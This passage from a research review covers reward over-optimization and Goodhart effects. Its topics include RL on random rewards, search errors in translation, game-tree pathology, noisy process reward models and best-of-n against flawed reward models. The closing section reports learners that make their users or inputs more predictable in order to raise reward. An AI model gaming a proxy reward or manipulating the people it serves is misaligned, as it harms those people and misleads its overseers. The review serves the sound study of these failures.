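The version of LiveMathBench in the table was released after the Qwen model. The first row is hard to explain without memorization, since nobody can deduce the exact wording of the second half of a problem from the first half.

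Wu and colleagues adopt Shao and colleagues' derivation of the clipping effect. They add that the tokens of a memorized answer already have high probabilities, which clipping pushes up further. Unlike Shao and colleagues, they believe this push brings out remembered answers rather than a general habit of reasoning in code.

To create a test that no model could have memorized, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. With correct rewards, accuracy rose steadily and ended above the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, training was unstable and produced at most small gains on five-step problems, which they attribute to the model learning the answer format. These gains faded on ten-step problems. Rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

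Wu and colleagues conclude that the model's mathematical ability cannot explain the gains on MATH-500. But the arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 in more than being new to the model. They require long decimal calculations, and the model was much less sure of its tokens, with a typical probability of about 0.5 on the ten-step problems. A model could be confident and correct on unseen problems of another kind, and clipping might then help without memorization. The correct reward also gave partial credit for near misses, while the random one was all or nothing.

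*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found a small improvement on LiveMathBench after training on spurious rewards. The model improved on the same questions whether the reward was correct, incorrect or random, which suggests that it had learned to present its answers properly.

The way questions are presented may also explain a good part of the gain on MATH-500. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, a fixed wrapper around each question, substantially lowers the base model's score. Training with random rewards mostly restored the score the untrained model got without the template. Similarly, Shao and colleagues found that when they put a paragraph of meaningless placeholder Latin before each question, the untrained model scored 68.8%, only 2 points below its score after training on coin-flip rewards. The starting score of 49.4% therefore understates what the model could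 already do.

### Algorithms that follow the true gradient

Another way to test the optimizer's role is to replace the whole algorithm. *Heuristics Considered Harmful* (Oertell, Zhan et al., 2025) compared PPO, GRPO, RLOO and REBEL on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with random rewards and with correct ones. PPO and GRPO both use clipping. RLOO is a plain policy gradient whose baseline is the average reward of the other answers in the group. REBEL fits the differences in reward between pairs of answers and approximates natural policy gradient.

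With random rewards, accuracy stayed flat under RLOO and REBEL. It changed considerably under PPO and GRPO, but not in a consistent direction. GRPO improved the model with one random seed and made it worse with another.

Oertell and colleagues then removed language from the problem by using a bandit with two options of equal average value. Plain policy gradient did not favor either option, while GRPO drifted towards whichever was more likely at the start, as the two-option calculation above predicts. This experiment is the cleanest evidence that the algorithm itself has a bias, because a bandit has no memorized answers or answer format.

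They propose random rewards as a routine test of optimizers, in which a faithful algorithm should produce a flat curve when averaged over seeds. The test also needs a run with correct rewards, since an algorithm that barely changes the model would also produce a flat curve. RLOO and REBEL did improve with correct rewards, but this does not fully rule out small steps as the reason their curves were flat with random ones. Progress in a consistent direction grows in proportion to the number of updates, while random movement grows only with its square root. A low learning rate can therefore allow real learning while keeping random drift too small to notice.

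The language-model results are less clear than the bandit results. A bias towards likely answers should push runs in the same direction on average, so a rise with one seed and a fall with another looks more like noise. Clipping might still contribute if it amplifies whichever behavior becomes more common early in a run.

### Gains with clipping switched off

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, report results that conflict with the clipping explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with coin-flip rewards, using the same learning rate, group size and clipping limit as Shao and colleagues, and repeated each condition several times. Runs without clipping often improved, and some runs with clipping got worse. When they tightened the limit to 15% or 10%, some runs still failed, and the successful ones all reached about 70%.

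They also observed that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and derived a bound on its influence. For their settings, the average size of the unclipped term in the objective is at least 17 times that of the correction from the upper clipping limit. From this they concluded that clipping supplies no meaningful learning signal.

The bound does not establish that much, because it limits the size of the correction but not its consistency, and a small consistent bias can dominate a long run. With random rewards, the unclipped term is positive as often as negative, so its total over n answers grows only like √n. A correction that always had the same sign would grow like n and match it after about 17², or roughly 290, answers, which is fewer than a single batch contains. The runs that improved without clipping are much better evidence, because they show that the gains do not require clipping.

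Chen and colleagues found that, with random rewards, entropy fell throughout training when clipping was on and rose when it was off. In theory, entropy rises because unclipped random updates tend to flatten a policy that is already lopsided enough. With two options, that means the more likely one has a probability above 0.824. By a more general version of this measure, the model was lopsided enough on 358 of 500 training questions.

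Accuracy could improve in either case, so lower entropy is not the general cause of the gains. Concentrating on likely answers raises accuracy on questions where those answers are right and lowers it where they are wrong. When Chen and colleagues trained the same model on harder problems from past AIME contests, clipping still lowered entropy, but accuracy fluctuated without improving much.

They also challenge the contamination explanation. They report gains from random rewards in two models outside the Qwen-Math series, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The second is a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. Without clipping, its score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before its updates became enormous and its performance collapsed. With clipping, it improved and stayed stable. A smaller Qwen-Math model, whose training data may also have included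 the test, did not achieve similar gains.

These models are not ideal for ruling out memorization. QwQ also comes from the Qwen team, and "Exploration vs Exploitation" is inconsistent about whether the Llama model's predecessors had seen MATH-500. Chen and colleagues limited the Llama model's answers to 8,192 tokens. Reasoning models write long answers, so some of the gain could come from the model finishing more of them within the limit.

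To explain why stronger models benefit, Chen and colleagues calculate how much credit coin flips take away from correct answers. If $n_c$ of G answers are correct, accurate rewards would give the correct ones a total advantage, before dividing by the standard deviation, of

$$\frac{n_c\,(G-n_c)}{G},$$

and random rewards destroy exactly this amount on average. The loss is 4 when 8 of 16 answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. Chen and colleagues take the smaller loss as the reason that strong models are more likely to improve. But the loss equals the entire signal in both cases, so on average nothing remains to learn from. The formula also gives the same loss for 2 correct answers as for 14. It can explain why accuracy fluctuates less in strong models, but not why it rises.

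### Where the studies conflict

The three sets of clipping experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B differ in ways that could matter.

| | Shao and colleagues | Oertell and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | DeepScaleR | MATH | DeepScaleR |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| With clipping | Consistent gains | Up or down, depending on the seed | Some gains, some losses |
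| Without clipping | No gain on average, widely scattered | Flat (RLOO and REBEL) | Frequent gains |

Chen and colleagues note that Oertell and colleagues also used smaller batches and cut answers off at 1,024 tokens. They attribute their disagreement with Shao and colleagues partly to the latter's prompt, which they say lacked the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box. But Shao and colleagues describe using Qwen's default prompt, which includes that instruction, so the conflict between the two most similar studies remains unexplained.

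The studies show that a higher score for a Qwen model on an older benchmark is not evidence that the reward taught it anything, because a reward with no information can produce most of the same rise. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect reward checkers, reaches a similar conclusion but treats the cause of the gains as an open question. There is no serious doubt about the mathematics of clipping, which makes the average update nonzero when the true gradient is zero. The bandit shows the resulting preference for likely options.

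It is still unclear how much of the change in a large language model comes from that bias and how much from random drift. It is also unclear how much of the higher score reflects memorized answers, better formatting or useful habits such as code reasoning. The effect may depend more on the match between model and task than on the model family. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two logic tasks, but not on the other tasks it tested.

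Separating these causes would take many runs with and without clipping, an equal number of updates in each, a starting score measured with the best available prompt, and test problems written after the model's release. None of these studies combines all four.

A single run on random rewards is weak evidence about whether the optimizer is biased. With 500 test questions, chance error in a score is only about 2 points, so a rise of 20 points is a real change in that model, but it is the result of only one random sequence of updates. Each update starts from the model that the previous one produced, so an early accident can affect every later update, and hundreds of steps do not count as hundreds of independent trials. If final scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points, even the average of four runs would have a standard error of 5 points. A single flat run is no more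 conclusive, since random drift can cancel the effect of a biased optimizer.

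## Experiments that make the search stronger or exact

Researchers can keep the scoring rule fixed and reduce the optimizer's errors, ideally by finding the highest-scoring output. If a separate measure shows that output quality improved, weak search was part of the problem. If scores rose but quality fell, the rule ranks some bad outputs above good ones, and the weaker search was hiding this flaw.

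Translation researchers call a failure to find the top-scored output a *search error* and a flaw in the scores a *model error*. Researchers can partly check for these errors without a better search by taking a good output from another source, such as a human translator, and scoring it under the same rule. If it scores higher than the system's output, the search missed it. If it scores lower, the rule ranks a worse output above a better one. The top-scored output may be neither of these two, so the check can't show what a perfect search would return.

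### Empty translations

The clearest example comes from the machine translation systems of the late 2010s. Such a system scores a translation y of a sentence x by its log-probability,

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

and looks for the translation with the highest score. There are too many possible translations to check them all, so most systems used *beam search*. It builds translations one token at a time and keeps only the k most probable partial translations at each step, where k is the beam width. With a width of 1, it is called greedy search.

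In older statistical systems, wider beams usually gave better translations. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tested neural systems on eight language pairs and found that quality almost always fell beyond some width. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian. Quality fell mainly because wider beams found shorter translations. Dividing each score by the translation's length improved the best result for five of the eight pairs, but quality still dropped with very wide beams.

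Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, replaced beam search with an exact search. Adding a token can only lower a translation's log-probability, so once the search has found a complete translation, it can discard every partial translation that scores lower. They used this method to translate 2,169 English sentences into German and scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

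| Search | BLEU | Top-scored translation missed | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the model's most probable translation was empty. Beam search never returned an empty translation, and these cases made up about nine in ten of its search errors. Beam search with a width of 100 took ten times as long as with a width of 10 and still missed the most probable translation for 53.6% of sentences.

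An empty translation can be more probable than a good one because each added token lowers a translation's probability. Suppose each token of a good translation has a probability of 80%, and the model gives a 0.1% probability to ending the sentence immediately. A good translation of 20 tokens has a probability of about 1.2%, well above the empty one's. At 40 tokens, its probability is only 0.013%, and the empty translation is more than seven times as probable. This fits the finding that the top-scored translation was empty for almost all source sentences longer than 40 tokens. Beam search avoids the problem because there are usually ten or more first words with a probability above 0.1%, so the empty translation falls out of the beam at the first step and cannot return.

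The scoring rule ranked empty translations highest, but the search was too weak to find them, so the two errors cancelled out. Improving the search without fixing the scoring rule allowed it to find the empty translations.

When Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out empty translations by requiring at least a quarter of the source's length, many of the top-scored translations were still less than half as long as the source. They also ran exact search with the length fixed to that of the beam-search translation, on the roughly half of the test set where this was fast enough. Exact search and beam search both scored 37.0 BLEU, so the remaining search errors made no difference to quality. Fixing the length to that of the human translation raised BLEU to 37.9, but that length isn't available when translating new text.

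### What beam search adds

Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, argue that beam search did more than fail in a lucky direction. They show that it is an exact search for a different objective. For greedy search, that objective is

$$\log P(y \mid x) - \lambda \sum_t \bigl(u_t(y_t) - \min_{y'} u_t(y')\bigr)^2,$$

where $u_t$ is a token's *surprisal*, or negative log-probability, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows when a translation uses a token much less probable than the best one available at that step. As λ increases without limit, the top-scored translation becomes the one that greedy search finds. A similar penalty on sets of translations gives beam search.

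Even a weak penalty can rule out an empty translation. In the 40-token example, the log-probabilities are −8.9 for the good translation and −6.9 for the empty one. Ending the sentence immediately means choosing a token with a surprisal of 6.9 when one with 0.2 was available. With λ = 0.1, the penalty for that choice is about 4.5, which lowers the empty translation's score to −11.4. The good translation receives no penalty if each of its tokens was the most probable at its step.

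The theorem alone is weak evidence, because its penalty refers directly to what greedy search would do. The experiments test the idea more independently by using other penalties on surprisal. On 1,000 English sentences translated into French, ordinary beam search scored 36.4 BLEU at width 5 and 14.7 at width 500. With the penalties, the scores at width 500 were about 36.

Meister and colleagues connect this to a theory from cognitive science that people prefer sentences whose information is spread evenly. Their results better support a narrower claim, that most of the benefit may come from avoiding very improbable tokens, because the penalties that measured evenness most directly worked less well than those that also discouraged high surprisal. In either case, part of what looked like search error was a useful correction to the score, and adding it to the scoring rule makes stronger search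 safe again.

Changing how the model learns its scores can also make stronger search safe. Stahlberg and Kumar (2022), in *Jam or Cream First?*, point out that a standard model's probabilities must sum to one, so several equally good translations have to split that total. They trained models to estimate, separately for each possible next token, whether it could continue a valid translation. A setting α controlled how strongly training lowered the scores of tokens that were not in the reference translation.

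| German to English | Beam search, width 4 | Exact search |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 39.6 | 23.7 |
| Separate estimates, α = 0.2 | 39.3 | 39.1 |

Exact search badly damaged translations with the standard model's scores but did almost no harm with the new ones, which is strong evidence that the flaw was in the original scores. With α near 1, however, exact search again returned translations that were much too short. Beam search did better with α at 0.5, reaching 40.3, so the best scoring rule for exact search was not the best for this weaker search.

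### Games in which looking further ahead hurts

Decades earlier, researchers saw stronger search give worse results in games. A program that uses *minimax* looks a fixed number of moves ahead and estimates how good each resulting position is. It then passes the estimates back up the tree of possible moves, taking the highest value on its own turns and the lowest on its opponent's. Looking further ahead usually helps, as in chess.

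*An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) found the opposite in a game invented by Judea Pearl. Two players take turns cutting a board of random 1s and 0s in half and discarding one half, and the last square decides the winner. The evaluation counts the 1s that remain. Nau compared this game with a version in which neighbouring positions tend to be similarly strong. The table shows how often the program picked the right move with 14 moves left, when one of its two options was a forced win and the other a forced loss.

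| Moves searched | Pearl's game | Version with similar neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 6 | 57.0% | 94.6% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |

In Pearl's game, searching 12 moves ahead was no better than tossing a coin. Deeper searches did worse even though their estimates were better, since the evaluation becomes more accurate towards the end of the game. Searching one more move ahead would have eliminated the problem, because the search would have reached positions with known outcomes.

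The damage comes from passing errors back up the tree. Suppose an evaluation labels positions as won or lost and is wrong 10% of the time, independently for each position. Each player has two moves, and a player in a won position has only one move that keeps the win. After one level of search, a lost position looks won if the evaluation misjudges either of the two positions that follow it, which happens 19% of the time. A won position looks lost 9% of the time. After two levels, both error rates are about 17%, and after six they are 35% and 38%. The optimizer's curse applies at every level, favouring each player in turn.

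*A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013, originally from the 1980s) describes the underlying mistake as statistical. Minimax is the right calculation for true values, but the minimax of estimated values is not a good estimate of the true minimax value.

Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, summarize three conditions that make the effect stronger, which Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) identified in *When is it better not to look ahead?*:

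- **Many moves per position.** With ten moves instead of two, the lost position in the example would look won 65% of the time after one level.
- **Little similarity between nearby positions.** If both moves from a won position kept the win, the program would have to misjudge both, which happens only 1% of the time.
- **A coarse evaluation.** An evaluation with few possible values, such as "won" and "lost", gives little information about which of several similar-looking positions is safer.

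Nau and colleagues also found that looking ahead sometimes hurt in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and a sliding-tile puzzle. The effect is therefore not limited to invented games, although deeper search still helps overall in chess.

A better evaluation can remove the problem even in Pearl's game. Abramson added a rule that recognizes some forced wins, such as a full row of 1s, well before the game ends. In 100 random games for each board size, deeper search no longer hurt in any case where it had with the old evaluation. Nau had suspected that most reasonable evaluations would fail in this game, so the result shows that the problem depended more on the choice of evaluation than he thought.

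Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo used, averages the evaluations of all the positions it has visited below a move, instead of taking the highest or lowest estimate at each level. A constant sets how widely it explores. Nguyen and Ramanujan studied it in artificial games with a *critical rate*, which is the chance that a move other than the designated best one gives up a win. They proved that with a critical rate of 1 and enough exploration, more search leads to worse decisions even if every evaluation is perfect.

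The proof relies on good and bad moves leading to similar mixtures of won and lost positions deeper in the game. With two moves per position, all positions after the opponent's reply to a good move are won, compared with half of those after a bad move. Two moves later, the shares of won positions are 75% and 62.5%, and after two more they are 69% and 66%. An average over many deep positions therefore hardly distinguishes good moves from bad ones.

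The theorem requires an exploration constant so large that the search visits positions almost regardless of how good they look. For a search of 1,000 positions, the constant must be at least about 8,500. In experiments with 500 games per setting and up to 100,000 search steps, however, the effect appeared at much lower values. It occurred in every tested setting with a critical rate of 1 and almost never with a rate of 0.5. About 40–50% of the chess positions sampled had a critical rate above 0.9, but the researchers did not show that more search makes the method worse in real chess. They also drew each position's evaluation independently, whereas a chess program's errors on neighbouring positions are likely to be related.

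These games limit what the experimental design can prove. Minimax with perfect evaluations would choose correctly at any depth, so the failure in the theorem comes from averaging, not the scores. More computation counts as stronger search only if it finds better options under the same scoring rule. Exact search for a translation does this by definition, but searching a larger tree may not.

### Step scores from Monte Carlo rollouts

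Language models that solve mathematics problems step by step raise a similar issue. A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution and can guide a search towards promising solutions. Training it on steps that people have labelled right or wrong is expensive, so many developers label the steps with Monte Carlo rollouts instead. A language model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the label depends on how many completions reach the correct final answer.

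This estimates how often a particular model will finish correctly from that step:

$$V(s) = P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{the model continues from step } s).$$

It does not estimate whether the step is right, because the model may recover from a wrong step or fail after a right one. A different model would therefore give the same step a different value.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, sampled eight completions from each step and labelled the step correct if any of them reached the right answer. If the model succeeds 20% of the time after a correct step, all eight completions will fail 17% of the time, and the step will be labelled incorrect. If the model succeeds 10% of the time after an incorrect step, that step will be labelled correct 57% of the time. Using 64 completions would almost eliminate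 the first error but raise the rate of the second to 99.9%. More sampling gives a better estimate of V, the chance of reaching the right answer from a step, but V is the wrong quantity for judging whether the step itself is correct.

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on three kinds of labels and tested them in two ways. In one, the reward model picked one of eight solutions and was scored on how often the final answer was correct. In the other, ProcessBench, it had to find the first wrong step or recognize that there was none. Its F1 score combines accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on sound ones.

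| Source of step labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judgements by a language model | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human judgements | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the labels in opposite orders. The differences in the best-of-8 column are small, and none of the three reward models beat taking the most common answer, which scored 66.2. The differences on ProcessBench are much larger, and the human labels did best there with less than a third of the data.

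This is partly because best-of-8 gives full credit for a correct answer with faulty reasoning. On such solutions, a model trained on human labels found the error 38.2% of the time on average, compared with 3.8% for one trained on a public set of Monte Carlo labels. A reward model that correctly marks these solutions down can lose points on best-of-8, so choosing reward models by that test favours those that mostly judge the final answer.

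How a search combines step scores also matters. Multiplying them makes sense if each is the probability that one step is right. But Monte Carlo scores are successive forecasts of the same outcome, so multiplying them counts the same uncertainty repeatedly. A solution whose forecasts rise from 0.5 to 0.8 to 1.0 would get 0.4, even though the last forecast gives it a 100% chance of success. Zhang and colleagues found that using only the last score worked better for models trained on Monte Carlo labels, while multiplying the scores or taking the lowest worked better for the others.

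They also tried keeping only solutions for which the rollouts and a language-model judge agreed on where the error was, which left about 40% of the data. On ProcessBench, training on this data worked as well as training on the judge's labels and clearly better than training on the unfiltered rollouts. *SCAN* (2025) also reports that Monte Carlo labels are very noisy and that models quickly overfit the noise, which limits the benefit of adding more data.

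Rollouts may still be useful for guiding a search. If the same model is going to finish the solution, its chance of success is a sensible thing to maximize. But developers go wrong when they treat a high chance of success as evidence that the reasoning so far is sound.

### Search guided by imperfect verifiers

A *verifier* is any model or program that scores candidate solutions, including a process reward model. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) treats beam search and best-of-n as one method with different settings for how often the verifier is used. Beam search scores partial solutions and discards the weak ones, while best-of-n scores only finished solutions. Checking more often can save a lot of computation, but it also creates more chances to discard a partial solution that would have turned out correct.

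*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared guided search with repeated sampling, which draws complete solutions without guidance, on two sets of mathematics problems. Guided search did better with few samples but fell behind as the number grew. This happened both with verifiers that predict eventual success and with those that judge individual steps.

A simple example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a guided search solves 80% of problems immediately but always discards the correct path on the other 20%, because the verifier scores its early steps too low. Suppose one unguided attempt has a 10% chance of solving each problem. Four attempts include a correct solution for only 34% of problems, but 16 attempts include one for 81%, and the percentage keeps rising with more attempts, although someone still has to identify the correct solution among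 the samples.

Either error could cause a crossing of this kind. The verifier may give wrong finished solutions the highest scores, which is a model error. Or it may rank finished solutions well but score their early steps inaccurately, so the search discards solutions that would have scored highest once finished. Using the same verifier to score correct solutions from unguided attempts would help show which error is responsible, as in the check with a human translation.

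Results also depend on how hard the search maximizes the scores. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with a 7-billion-parameter verifier, increasing both the number of solutions and the number of options per step from 1 to 8. Beam search stayed competitive on MATH, a set of competition problems, but on SciQA, a set of science questions, it got substantially worse with more computation. Methods that sample in proportion to the scores, instead of always keeping the highest, were steadier. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) develops a theory of such sampling methods, including ones that can undo earlier steps.

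Stronger search does not always expose a flaw in the objective. In image generation, *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) found that beam search matched images to prompts better than random search while using 54% of the computation. The results still depended on the verifier. A verifier that rates visual appeal can favour attractive images that omit details of the prompt, while one that rates agreement with the prompt can favour ugly images.

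Repeated sampling has its own limit if a flawed test decides when to stop. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes an earlier result for programming problems, where a model can keep writing programs until one passes a set of unit tests. Suppose a fraction p of programs are correct and always pass, and a fraction f of the wrong ones pass too. The share of accepted programs that are correct is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

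With p = 0.2 and f = 0.1, this is 71%, and more attempts cannot raise it. If the model cannot solve a problem at all, 20 attempts still have an 88% chance of producing a wrong program that passes. When accepting a wrong program does serious harm, the best number of attempts is often small.

Checking only final answers in mathematics leaves a similar gap. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic grading with manual checks of the reasoning. Automatic grading gave higher accuracy no matter how many solutions the search sampled. On harder problems, where people are most tempted to search more, a larger share of correct answers had faulty reasoning.

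## Experiments that change the algorithm and keep the reward

Researchers can also keep the reward fixed and switch to a different kind of optimizer, for example from best-of-n to reinforcement learning. If a behaviour appears under only one optimizer, this suggests that the optimizer is the cause, whereas a behaviour that appears under all of them suggests a problem with the reward.

Neither inference is certain. Both optimizers may share a weakness that comes from something other than the reward, such as the model they start from. One optimizer may also miss a loophole only because it has made less progress. It helps to compare the specified reward each optimizer reached. If the badly behaved model got a higher reward, it found a loophole that the other missed, and the reward is at fault. If it got a lower reward, its optimizer failed to maximize the reward.

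### Gradient descent and random sampling

In 2019, Scott Garrabrant, a co-author of the taxonomy of Goodhart's law described earlier, asked whether gradient descent exploits a flawed proxy more than random sampling does. Gradient descent takes repeated small steps from a starting point, each in the direction that improves the score fastest, but discussions of over-optimization often treat every optimizer as a form of best-of-n.

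Gradient descent and random sampling can find different flaws. Suppose 0.1% of all options have a very high proxy score by mistake. If scores slope up towards these options from 30% of the space, gradient descent from a random start reaches them 30% of the time, while a sample of 100 random options includes one only about 10% of the time. If no slope leads to them, gradient descent almost never finds them, but the random sample still has about a 10% chance of including one.

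Garrabrant proposed taking options that different methods had selected, and comparing the true values of those with equal proxy scores. Two researchers tried this with small neural networks. One network with ten inputs defined the true value, and a second network, trained on 50 examples of the first one's output, served as the proxy. The researchers drew a million random points and moved each one 50 steps up the proxy's slope. At equal proxy scores, the moved points usually had lower true values than the random ones.

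The result reversed when the researchers trained the proxy to match the true function's slopes at the 50 points instead of its values. Gradient descent relies on slopes, so it did better than sampling with this proxy. Neither method is therefore safer in general, at least in this toy setting.

The researchers also checked best-of-100 sampling, which gave the same true values as plain random sampling at each proxy score. This is mathematically expected, because best-of-n chooses by score alone and so cannot favour one option over another with the same score.

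Comparing methods at equal proxy scores also avoids having to measure how much each one has optimized. One proposed measure counts picking the best of $2^k$ random options as k bits of optimization. *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects* argues that this measure does not apply to gradient descent, which searches one region closely and leaves the rest unexplored. Drawing more random samples always strengthens selection, but a gradient search may run long only because it is inefficient.

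### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning against one reward model

In their 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues used KL divergence from the initial model as the measure of optimization. They optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against the same proxy reward models in two ways, with best-of-n and with PPO, and tracked the gold score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

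$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Both α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, α describes the early gains and β the later harm. The gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-n and at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning. By these formulas, the gain falls back to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so optimizing against them did less harm.

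Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. Their formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold near the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

Plotted against KL divergence, reinforcement learning looks slower than best-of-n both at improving the model and at over-optimizing it. But the comparison is unfair, because the two methods use KL very differently. For best-of-n the divergence is

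$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is only 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. PPO builds each change on the previous ones, and without a penalty its divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of those changes have no effect on either the proxy or the gold score but still add to the divergence.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a small example of the same point. A model gives three worthless outputs equally often, and the proxy wrongly gives one of them a score of 1. Raising that output's probability from 33% to 40% makes the proxy more misleading, with a KL divergence of only about 0.013. A different change, which lowers its probability to 15%, makes the proxy less misleading even though the divergence is 0.28.

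When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two scores, but its gold score peaked higher. The gold score eventually fell under both methods, which is good evidence that the reward model caused the decline. The remaining difference may come from the optimizers, since PPO, unlike best-of-n, can favour some answers over others with the same score. But the difference doesn't measure that effect cleanly, because two methods with the same average proxy score can differ in how widely their scores spread.

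In experiments by Gao and colleagues, adding a KL penalty to PPO made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping early would, but did not improve the score at any given KL divergence. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Over-optimization also occurs in direct alignment algorithms, which train a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of gold scores. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. These results are weaker evidence about the cause of over-optimization, because these methods do not share a fixed reward model with PPO.

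Which optimizer does the most damage can depend on where the reward is wrong. Wahi calculated this exactly for a model with five possible outputs and an average true reward of 0.31. The optimizers included best-of-n and one that could shift the output probabilities only in a limited way, as a stand-in for changing a prompt. When the proxy overrated a rare output, the true reward fell to 0.10 under best-of-n with thousands of samples but rose to 0.60 under the limited optimizer. When the proxy overrated the most common output, the true reward fell to 0.04 under the limited optimizer. The distributions were constructed, so the results show that this can happen but not how often it does.

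### Selection that stops short of the highest score

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-n can do worse as n grows, and that another way of choosing among the same model's answers avoids this. It measures a reward model's error as the average squared error on the base model's answers. This average can be small even if rare answers get badly wrong scores.

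Suppose 20% of a model's answers are good, 1% are bad but get the highest score, and the rest are bad and score low. Best-of-n returns a good answer if the n answers include at least one good one and no overrated ones. The chance is 20% when n is 1, 81% when n is 10, 37% when n is 100, and less than 1% when n is 500.

The alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which grows quickly when a policy makes rare answers much more common. The ideal policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by an amount proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold. Suppose good answers in the example score 0.9, overrated ones 1 and the rest 0, and the threshold is 0. The good answers then get a weight of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and the overrated ones 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, so the policy returns a good answer 95% of the time. Drawing more samples approximates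 this policy more closely but does not push it further towards the overrated answers.

Huang and colleagues tested best-of-n and the alternative on GSM8K with the same reward model. As n increased, accuracy under best-of-n rose and then fell, while the reward stayed high. Under the alternative, accuracy did not fall, and the reward eventually stopped rising.

The decline appeared only under best-of-n, but the error was in the reward, which was inaccurate for rare answers. Best-of-n found answers with higher specified reward, as an optimizer should. The other method did better because it stopped short of maximizing that reward. Changing the optimizer can therefore be a good remedy for an error in the reward.

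No optimizer can remove the problem entirely. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error, and let C measure how much more common a better policy makes its answers than the base model does. Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method there are cases in which it falls short of that policy by at least

$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

If the better policy always gives an answer that the base model gives 1% of the time, C is 100. With ε² = 0.01, the shortfall can then be at least 0.25, whatever the method.

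### Learners that change their own inputs

A recommendation system can predict clicks more accurately by learning about its users or by making them more predictable. Designers usually want only the first. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied whether changing the training algorithm, while keeping the performance measure the same, could lead a system to make its users more predictable.

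The experiments added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. In one test, each learner repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect, and its reward depended on both its current choice and its previous one.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
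|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always increases the immediate reward by 0.5 but reduces the reward at the next step by 1. The learners used a basic policy gradient that counted only the current reward, so they should have defected. Krueger and colleagues wanted them to defect, because a learner that ignores the future has no incentive to manipulate its surroundings.

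The learners almost always defected without population-based training, but often cooperated when it was used with large populations. A learner that has been cooperating for a while earns 0 per step and one that has been defecting earns −0.5, so population-based training copies the cooperators. A second test, in which a wrong prediction made later predictions easier, gave a similar result.

Q-learning can also do this without population-based training. Krueger and colleagues ran it with no outer procedure, again counting only the current reward, and in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. The algorithm tends to repeat its choices, so most of its defections follow other defections and earn −0.5, while most of its cooperation follows cooperation and earns 0. Its estimates did not separate the effect of the previous choice from that of the current one.

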